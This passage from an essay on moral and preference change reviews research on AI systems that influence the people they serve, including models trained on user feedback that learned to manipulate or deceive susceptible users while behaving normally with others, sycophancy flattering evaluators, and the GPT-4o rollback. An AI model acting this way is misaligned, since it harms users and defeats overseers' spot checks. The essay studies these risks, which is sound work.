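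Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing the weights but no formula that fixes them for everyone, so reasonable people can differ a good deal. One consideration, which draws on Parfit's idea, is how closely a self is connected to the present one. Another is that we may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us.

The freedom to choose these weights suits a healthy person planning her own future, because she can pick ones she is willing to live with. It is harder to apply to Margo, who can no longer choose. If her earlier self sets the weights, she may give the patient she will become almost none, and the result is Dworkin's view again. A simple rule would not be neutral either. If she opposed treatment for 25 years and then lived contentedly with dementia for 5, weighting by time would give her earlier wishes five-sixths of the total, while counting only the selves who will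 live with the result would give those wishes no weight.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Pettigrew as part of the philosophical case against AI systems that freeze people's preferences. His theory does count against ignoring later selves, but it doesn't generally support following a person's most recent wishes, because past preferences may outweigh them.

### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

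Pettigrew's sum requires a person to estimate how her future self will value things. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether she can. Paul argues that some experiences teach us something we can learn only by having them, and also change what we care about most. Having a first child is one of her main examples. Beforehand, a woman doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't give it a value by imagining it. She also can't simply rely on her current preferences, because parenthood may replace them.

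Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience if they want to discover who they will become. This reason fits dementia poorly, because few people would choose dementia out of curiosity, and it gradually takes away their ability to reflect on what they have discovered.

The main reply to Paul, which Pettigrew has also made, is that we can learn from other people. A woman who doesn't know what parenthood feels like can still find out how satisfied parents similar to her tend to be, and use this to estimate how she would value it. Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets statistics replace her own view of how she wants to live.

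The reply works fairly well for the spinal injuries in the previous section, because people who live with them can describe their lives. Most people with advanced dementia can't describe theirs in detail, and none recover to compare life before and after. That leaves mostly the testimony of observers such as Firlik, who can report that a patient smiles but not what she would say about her life if she could consider it as a whole.

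People with early dementia are better placed than healthy people to judge what is coming, which is a reason to revisit a directive after a diagnosis. The RTE gives more weight to a directive that the patient has updated or confirmed, and asks patients to describe as concretely as possible when they would want to die. But by the time patients have more experience of the disease, their judgment may be failing. The woman in The Hague revised her directive about two and a half years after first writing it, and her doctor and five tribunals disagreed about the new wording.

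## AI systems that change the preferences they serve

In the earlier cases, people changed their minds because of illness, experience or argument, or were simply inconsistent. AI systems can also change people's preferences, and doing so is sometimes the easiest way for a system to satisfy people.

In experiments, advice from a chatbot has shifted people's moral judgments, at least within a single sitting. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when its own actions can change a person's preferences, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight objectives and find that each either can reward influence people wouldn't want or tends to keep the system from doing much. The result is less bleak than it sounds, partly because it rests on small invented examples in which the system has few useful things to do.

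### Advice that moves moral judgments

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment by Lok Chan and colleagues, participants judged whether patients should receive a kidney and got random feedback on their decision-making that they were told came from an AI system. The researchers found some evidence that this feedback influenced participants' judgments. Feedback attributed to human experts had different effects.

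Random feedback contains no information about the patients or about ethics. This rules out the most favourable explanation, that the AI gave people a good reason to change their answers.

For *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans to judge dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Participants moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

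Ordinary inconsistency can't explain this difference, because it would affect both groups alike. Some participants may have found the argument convincing, but which one they saw was random. They answered right after reading it, so the study doesn't show whether the shift lasted more than a few minutes.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, examines sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users or agree with them too readily. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained on their ratings would get more sycophancy.

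There is also evidence that AI systems can change political and factual opinions, and Tomašev and colleagues summarise some of this evidence. In one randomised experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. In a third, brief conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

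These results can't replace evidence about moral judgments. A chatbot can rebut a conspiracy theory with facts, but facts can't determine how many years on a waiting list should outweigh a year of life. Moral views might be easier to change for that reason, or harder because people care more about them.

### A decision process with a changing person

Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her original instructions or her new ones.

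In a second version, engineers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than nagging them. So it soothes Alice, who keeps eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Engineers usually describe problems like this as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. The reward function never changes, so the framework includes the static-target assumption.

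Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Θ contains the cognitive states θ that the person can be in, where a cognitive state covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

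T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

An AI system's action can change the person it serves. Any step can also be scored from the viewpoint of any cognitive state, including one the person isn't in at the time. This is realistic, since a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

If one policy scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and a designer has to choose an objective that specifies which states' scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard training methods then apply in principle, but they don't determine which objective to choose.

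### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his normal state. He scores the two actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

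One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences, but every later one scores +100. Over H steps, the totals are

always influence: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

never influence: 10H.

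Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three steps, influence scores 100 and inaction 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. So influence scores higher whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, although Bob objects to it at the outset.

Changing the scores would not fix this objective, because Bob before and after his conversion could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. A defender of the objective might say that if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first act of influence a much lower score. That score would have to be below −800 to deter the system over ten steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response.

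The objective also assumes that scores from different versions of Bob are on the same scale, which was also a problem for Pettigrew's weighted sum in the dementia case. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state. After being influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because she scores both options higher once she has been influenced. Maximizing real-time reward therefore favors influencing her, even though both versions of her prefer inaction.

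Bob's case seems easy because most readers side with his original self. Carroll and colleagues test this reaction with a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but she will be glad of it once she has started exercising. Many people would side with her changed self. But the two cases have identical scores and transitions, so no general rule based only on those can favour both the original Bob and the changed Diana.

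This is partly because people in the model can score the system's actions but can't say directly how they would like their own preferences to develop, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. An assistant could ask them. That would often distinguish cases like Diana's from cases like Bob's, because Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. But Diana's answer might also depend on when the assistant asked.

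### The reluctant poet

Another response to Bob's case is to score everything by the preferences he had at the start. This turns the static-target assumption into an objective. It protects Bob if the engineers measured his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories. If they measured them afterwards, the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist, and if he recovered on his own, it would try to convert him back.

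Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those early preferences might encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". Measuring Charlie's preferences again may not help, since he may ask to keep thinking that way.

Such a system can still have a reason to change someone, even though the change can't affect the scores. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

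Becoming a poet scores highly under Derek's initial preferences, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps encouraging him. Living as a poet changes his preferences, though the assistant is not aiming to change them. Under his new preferences, every further step scores −10, so fifty steps total −500, and a longer life as a poet would score even lower.

Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, so a friend who encouraged him would not obviously have wronged him. It is harder to defend an assistant that keeps encouraging him after he has tried poetry and wants to stop.

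### Why a shorter horizon doesn't solve it

The system gains by influencing Bob only if it looks at least three steps ahead. An obvious remedy is to train myopic systems, which consider only the next step.

Planning further ahead can make a recommender system serve less clickbait. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than ordinary news, but it leaves users disillusioned and lowers their engagement with everything the system recommends afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead therefore serves clickbait, while one that plans for two steps serves news first and clickbait last, when there is no later engagement to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

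Lengthening the horizon has three effects:

- it makes slower kinds of influence possible;
- it gives the system more time to profit from influence that is costly at first;
- it lets the system take account of harm that appears later.

The first two make influence more attractive, and the third makes it less so. Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward will favour influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the original person ever could. The proof covers a simple class of problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way to return to the original state.

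The harm may also appear only after a very long time. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the per-step reward eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who saw harmless behaviour at a horizon of 5 could not conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe.

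It can even be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The site seems to choose one step at a time, but it can gradually learn to plan whole sessions if engineers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions that its own recommendations produce. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this retraining converges on the policy that a long-horizon system would have learned. Frequent retraining can therefore lead a system to learn to change users' preferences, even though it also helps the system keep up when those preferences change.

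### Eight objectives

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, who scores everything | Ignores earlier objections, so one successful act of manipulation is enough |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, who scores everything | Causes lock-in and can push people into lives they come to hate, as with Derek |
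| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Can't support improvements beyond the natural course, still makes Derek a poet and still serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Rules out helpful influence and may allow little beyond inaction |
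| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still serves clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and pursuing its goals can still lead the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person that could come about | Often only inaction passes |

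Under final reward, the best policy keeps Derek in poetry until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition returns before he does the scoring. He therefore approves of years that he hated at the time.

Privileged reward is attractive if there is a true set of preferences behind the changing ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the idea that people's preferences change only because they learn what they wanted all along. If so, an AI system could aim for those underlying preferences. They call this a partial solution, because some changes leave a person neither better informed nor more rational. Carroll and colleagues object that finding the true preferences would require either a perfect model of human bias or a person giving feedback in ideal conditions, and neither is available.

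The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob's original self rates any influence below inaction, so the system does nothing.

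The rule doesn't always lead to inaction. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but would still agree with their present self that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career.

However, this objective can rule out an action because of the preferences of a version of the person who may never exist. Suppose the system could also show Bob reliable news, which he would enjoy now but would hate if he became a conspiracy theorist. The objective forbids showing it even if he never becomes one, because the system could make him one. If the designers remove the system's ability to show conspiracy theories, and Bob wouldn't come to believe them otherwise, that version of him is no longer possible and its preferences no longer count. Hard limits on what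 a system can do may therefore allow it to help people in more ways.

### Which objective do real systems have?

Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives with existing training methods. Training recommender systems by reinforcement learning resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF for language models resembles optimizing final reward, because evaluators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can then score well by flattering evaluators, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them. Learning a reward model first and then optimizing it over long conversations may resemble optimizing initial reward.

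These comparisons are loose. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF for language models under myopic reward, because it can be seen as optimizing one response at a time. They say the treatment of changing preferences is implicit in most of the methods, so the classification depends on what counts as a step and whose feedback the engineers use.

The comparisons also need three simplifying assumptions. The system must be able to infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes. Different people in the same state must respond to the system in the same way. And the training must cover enough of the situations and cognitive states that the system will encounter in its users.

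The first assumption is particularly doubtful for ordinary RLHF. A recommender gets feedback from the person it recommends things to, but RLHF feedback often comes from a paid evaluator judging a conversation that someone else might have. A response that manipulates the evaluator changes the evaluator's preferences, not the user's. The trained model may still manipulate users, depending on how well the tactics carry over. Carroll and colleagues think that influence incentives would almost certainly remain if their assumptions failed, but would be harder to analyse.

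### Systems trained on user feedback

When companies train models on users' own ratings, the evaluators and the users are the same people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training by using reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

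This is direct evidence that training can produce the behaviour, and it shows why average ratings or spot checks might miss it. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how susceptible they were. The models exploited weaknesses that users already had, which is different from gradually changing what a real person values.

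A commercial system provided a milder example in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. The episode fits the analysis of final reward, since people rated answers after reading them, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone's preferences.

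### How far the negative result goes

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They chose the rewards by hand, as numbers a person might plausibly give if asked, and their judgments of the resulting behaviour are openly normative.

By those verdicts, some of the objectives are much worse than others. In the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues compare all eight objectives, real-time reward produces clearly undesirable behaviour only in Bob's case, and constrained real-time reward never does. The constrained version is too cautious, but the examples exaggerate this because they give the system little to do except influence someone or leave them alone. A real assistant has other tasks, such as booking a train or checking a drug dose, which the constraint would permit if they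 didn't affect the person's preferences.

Taken literally, the constraint is still too strict, because it requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. Even having the system book a train could affect them slightly. A usable version would have to allow small deviations and set a limit on their size.

It would also need a definition of "without the system". In the clickbait example, the recommender has to show the user something, so Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The problem is harder for an assistant that someone has used daily for three years, because she wouldn't become the person she would have been without it if it stopped answering.

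A developer could estimate how users' moral preferences would have changed without an AI assistant by giving a randomly chosen group of users access to it several months later than the rest. The difference between the two groups' preferences would then measure the assistant's average influence over that period. This method can't show how a particular user would have developed, and it becomes less informative if the people who are waiting use a rival assistant.

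Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions affect them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the dilemma remains even with full knowledge. They are right about the choice between selves, but in practice, as the kidney surveys showed, it can also be hard to tell from someone's answers whether their preferences have changed at all, let alone whether an AI system changed them.

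The analysis rules out a simple formula that works everywhere, but Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful about practice. They point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose preferences count, and that societies hold elections even though no method of combining votes meets every reasonable requirement. They expect that AI systems could make similarly acceptable compromises.

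### Limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran build on this work but think its most cautious objective makes alignment trivial. They say that inaction always satisfies it, so a system would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the objective is not quite right, because inaction is always unambiguously desirable but not always Pareto-efficient. In Taylor's case, both careers beat it. Their practical worry is still reasonable, because the more ways a person could change, the more possible versions of them can veto an action.

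Their alternative is to have the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being while obeying limits on how it may change them. They treat a person's preferences as layered, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences, and it separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames a choice. Their criteria for acceptable change, mentioned in the first section, become five constraints:

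- conflict between the layers should stay below a set level;
- the person should endorse the overall course of events when looking back at the end;
- the system should move preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone;
- it should not increase factual errors in beliefs that affect the person's preferences;
- when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

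The constraints have to work together. Bob's conversion would satisfy the second, since he is happy with it afterward. The fourth would rule out his conversion, assuming the conspiracy theories are false, but still allow the trainer to nudge Diana. The fourth constraint can separate these two cases, which score identically in Carroll and colleagues' model, because it uses information about beliefs that the scores leave out.

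The third constraint allows the small deviations that constrained real-time reward forbids. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, which need not be inaction. For an educational system, for example, the baseline could be a human tutor. At each step, the gap is

gap(t) = distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline).

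The gaps may add up to no more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may exceed a set maximum.

This formula needs more work because it counts a single lasting change again every month. Suppose a member of a transplant committee would give waiting time a weight of 0.20 under the baseline, but an assistant moves her to 0.22 in the first month and she stays there. The formula adds the gap of 0.02 every month, so a budget of 0.30 runs out after 15 months, even though her weight hasn't changed since the first. A lasting change for the better would use up the budget in the same way.

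Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast preferences move, but the gap at each step measures how far they have moved in total. The formula also compares only averages. If the assistant were equally likely to push her to 0.10 or to 0.30, her expected weight would still be 0.20 and the measured gap would be zero. Limiting the change in the gap from one step to the next would probably fix the first fault, and comparing the full range of likely outcomes would probably fix the second.

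The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that limiting change protects people from manipulation but can preserve preferences shaped by addiction or discrimination. Their paper contains no experiments and does not specify the size of the budget, the measure of distance or the baseline. They suggest that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a therapy chatbot that remembers its users for years would face tighter limits than a tool people use once.

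These constraints protect moral judgments the least. The rule about errors covers only factual mistakes, and Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreement. An assistant could persuade the committee member that waiting time should count for more without giving her any false beliefs. The influence budget would limit how much her view changed, but it would apply equally to a good argument and a flattering one.

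A hospital could test such a change before adopting it. The assistant could present the best case for each patient, in random order, and then ask for her judgment. If she keeps her new weight after reading the arguments on both sides, and still holds it some weeks later without the assistant, the hospital could reasonably use it to replace the old one. If her weight shifts toward whichever argument she read last, as the judgments in the ChatGPT experiment tended to follow the advice, the hospital should keep her earlier weight and leave the answers she gave after the advice out of the training data.

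## Moral change across a society, and the risk of freezing it

When millions of people take advice from a handful of AI systems, even a slight influence on each person could slow or redirect moral change across a society. The usual worry is value lock-in, in which systems trained on past judgments keep repeating those judgments to people who would otherwise have abandoned them. Researchers have studied this with language models trained on old texts and with equations for how users and assistants affect each other. These methods show how a society's moral views could stop changing, but not whether further change would have made the society better off.

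### Thirty years of American opinion

In 1996, 27% of American adults wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023 and has since fallen to 65%. The share who find same-sex relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% in May 2026.

Most of the recent fall is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats stayed at 87%. Some of the Republican drop could come from supporters leaving the party rather than changing their views, but switching parties can't lower the national figure. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that acceptance of birth control also fell after 2022, from 92% to 83%, as did acceptance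 of having a baby outside marriage, from 70% to 58%.

In the latest Gallup (2026) results, 81% of people aged 18 to 34 find same-sex relations acceptable, compared with 64% of those aged 35 to 54 and 48% of those over 54. National acceptance nevertheless fell 9 points in four years. If everyone kept the same view for life, it would have kept rising as the young replaced the old, so many people must have changed their answer.

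Replacement can't account for all of the earlier rise either. Very roughly, 40% of the adults of 2022 were children, unborn or living abroad in 2001. Suppose 81% of these newcomers accepted same-sex relations, and everyone else kept their 2001 view, with 45% accepting. That 45% is a little higher than the 40% acceptance among all adults in 2001, because the people who died in between were older and probably less accepting. Acceptance would then have reached about 59%. The other 12 points of the rise must have come from people who changed their minds.

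### Changed minds and new generations

Gallup questions different people each year, so its polls can't show directly who changed. For that, researchers need a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how a person answers:

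active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

settled disposition: answer = personal baseline + temporary influences.

The third interview helps show whether people update their views or keep returning to a baseline. If they update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they keep returning to a baseline, both answers should predict the third equally well.

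One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have kept their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference, 18 people, as the evidence of lasting change. A better estimate of the number of lasting changes is 37, because 37 plus half of the remaining 220 makes 147. Even 37 people are less than 2% of the sample.

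Of the 183 questions and scales tested, 75 showed no sign of lasting change in individuals' views. All six on gay rights showed signs of such change. Views on legalising marijuana had also shifted a great deal nationally, but seem to have done so mainly because younger people replaced older ones. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under.

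If everyone in a society moves the same distance in the same direction, the method doesn't count the shift as updating. The panels were also short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels, and points out that the belief that adults are stable conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. The two findings can be reconciled because rare changes add up. If 1.6% of people change their minds for good every two years, as with the abortion question, about 15% will have done so within twenty years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* similarly sums up the field by saying that people sometimes make substantial shifts, but lasting change in adulthood is infrequent on most matters.

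How quickly a personal assistant should update its estimate of a user's moral views therefore depends on the issue. On most moral questions, a user's answer from four years ago predicts her present view about as well as her answer from two years ago, so giving old answers less weight would throw away useful data. On gay rights, however, an assistant that averaged answers over many years would have lagged behind the users who changed their views.

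A chatbot that serves everyone from one pooled set of judgments would also need new evaluators from time to time, because of generational replacement.

The age pattern also suggests that an AI system's influence would matter most among young people. Generational change depends on young people forming views that differ from their elders'. If they form their views partly in conversation with a system trained on their elders' judgments, change could slow even if the system never changes the minds of adults with settled views. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

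### Nine centuries in eighteen models

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to turn moral change over centuries into a test for alignment methods. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and further trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on each century's texts. They did this with two sizes of model for each of nine centuries, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of their time. To compare the models' values, they asked each one 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. Two models count as similar if their 19 numbers form a similar pattern.

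ProgressGym has three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time:

- In PG-Follow, an algorithm receives preferences from the current century's model and has to match that century's values.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same information but has to come close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the influence runs both ways. The researchers also train the stand-in for humanity on the AI system's outputs, then check whether it still develops as the historical models did.

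The simplest algorithm reruns RLHF or DPO in each century on the latest preferences. The alternative is to forecast future preferences and train on the forecast. The more ambitious version looks two centuries ahead and assumes that the latest change will continue at the same rate:

forecast = 3 × latest preference − 2 × previous preference.

The data record each preference as +1 or −1. A preference that stayed at +1 gets a forecast of 1, but one that flipped from −1 to +1 gets a forecast of 5. The method therefore puts most weight on the preferences that changed most recently, whether the change was a moral awakening or an error in the data.

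The table shows the best score for each approach. Higher is better, and scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

| | Follow: RLHF / DPO | Predict: RLHF / DPO | Coevolve: RLHF / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the current century | 4.3 / 7.0 | 23.3 / 31.7 | 38.6 / 36.7 |
| First-order forecast, one century ahead | 6.2 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 31.3 | failed / 36.5 |
| Second-order forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.8 / 6.7 | 29.5 / 30.1 | failed / 39.0 |

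With DPO, training on the current century worked better than forecasting, even in the prediction task. With RLHF, forecasting did better in the first two tasks but left the model unable to follow instructions in the third. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

According to the published formula, the first-order forecast repeats the latest century's preferences, so it should do exactly as well as training on the current century. The two nearly match with DPO but are far apart with RLHF, with scores of 0.6 and 3.6 in one version of the Follow task. Unless the software differs from the formula, gaps of this size come from instability in training. They are as large as most of the gaps between methods, which is a further reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the first-order forecast's weak results may reflect how complicated moral progress is,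 but training instability is a simpler explanation.

The models are also weak stand-ins for people of past centuries. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval writing, and another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English. By the published document counts, over two-thirds of the corpus is legal documents, and much of the rest comes from an archive of early printed books. A difference between the models of two centuries may therefore reflect a change in the kind of text that survives. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends, and that nearly all the texts come from a narrow range of cultures.

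### A trend is not yet progress

Better models would not remove the main objection, which is that the approach assumes the direction history took was progress. The scores for prediction and coevolution give extra weight to later centuries, so an algorithm scores well by resembling the future, whatever that future is like. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless describe the approach as value-neutral, on the grounds that it makes no assumption about which direction is progress.

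Over several centuries, moral change has arguably been mostly for the better. Few people today would want to bring back slavery or public torture. But we condemn slavery because of what it did to the enslaved, a reason people could have given in any century, and not because opposition to it came later. The Atlantic slave trade grew for much of its history, so an algorithm extrapolating from the trend in 1750 would probably have predicted more of it.

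Extrapolation can also produce inaccurate forecasts. Acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States rose by about 1.5 points a year from 2001 to 2022. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of 77% for 2026, but the actual figure was 62%. A forecast of no change after 2022 would have been closer. Some people see the recent fall as a loss and others as a correction, and no one can tell from the trend alone which view is right.

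In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues discuss another route, in which AI systems would help people reason about moral philosophy. They note that this might produce new moral concepts, while methods based on past data may only amplify existing ones. This route also resembles how American transplant rules changed, since critics there won by pointing out specific faults. But the reasoning would come from systems that have absorbed the same blind spots as everyone else.

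### An assistant one step behind

Tomašev and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, published their model in July 2026. It covers a shorter period than ProgressGym, within one generation, and gives every person an assistant that both learns from its user and influences them. It has three main quantities:

- V, the user's values;
- M, the assistant's estimate of the user's values;
- E, the values that would serve people best under present conditions, which Tomašev and colleagues call the environment.

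In the simulations each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but a single number is enough to see how the model works. At every step the values change as follows:

change in V = w × (E − V) + s × (neighbours' average − V) + a × (M − V) + a small random step

change in M = r × (V − M).

The first term in V's rule is learning. People whose values suit their circumstances badly get poor results and adjust their values at rate w. The second term is social influence, with strength s. In the third, the assistant pulls the user towards M, its own picture of them, with strength a. Tomašev and colleagues call this the alignment strength, though they admit that the term is unusual and that "influence" might do as well. The assistant updates M at rate r, so M is always somewhat out of date while V is changing.

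Suppose E moves at a steady speed v and all users move together. The social term is then zero, because nobody differs from their neighbours. Leaving out the random steps, V and M eventually move at speed v as well, each a constant distance behind. The rule for M gives

v = r × (V − M), so V − M = v/r.

Putting this into the rule for V gives

v = w × (E − V) − a × (v/r),

and therefore

lag = E − V = (v/w) × (1 + a/r).

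With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, a = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the lag is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. Without the assistant, it would be 0.1. The user is therefore 50 time steps behind the environment instead of 10.

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formula for one user with one assistant. In an appendix, they also show that social influence has no effect on the population's average when everyone faces the same environment and neighbours influence each other equally, so in this model talking to each other doesn't help people catch up.

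The user would have trouble noticing the problem. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/r, or 0.2 here, however strongly the assistant influences her. To her, the assistant seems fairly well aligned, even though her values and its estimate are both well behind the environment. The model assumes that people use an assistant more when it matches their values. With the paper's default settings, she would still rely on it 82% of the time, or 90% if flattery hid half of the mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When the assistant acts for her, it acts on values that are 0.7 behind the environment.

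The lag grows further if she also learns about the world through the assistant. If half of what she perceives comes from its picture of her values instead of the environment, her lag rises from 0.5 to 1.2.

### Shocks, institutions and adaptive assistants

The standard simulation has 1,000 users and runs for 10,000 steps. To study sudden changes, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery was much slower when alignment strength was above 0.25 and the assistant's updating rate was below 0.1.

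In another run, the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30, and the simulation ended at step 150. Users with an alignment strength of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with a strength of 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this second group as trapped, but they also prove that the basic model always settles at its equilibrium eventually. With their default rates (w = 0.05 and r = 0.1), the equations imply that users get halfway to the new values after about 14 steps with no assistant, 25 steps with an assistant at a strength of 0.1, and 80 steps at 0.5. In the last case, more than a third of the distance remains when the run stops. Lock-in in the basic model is a long delay rather than a permanent state, although a delay of decades would still be bad for the people who live through it.

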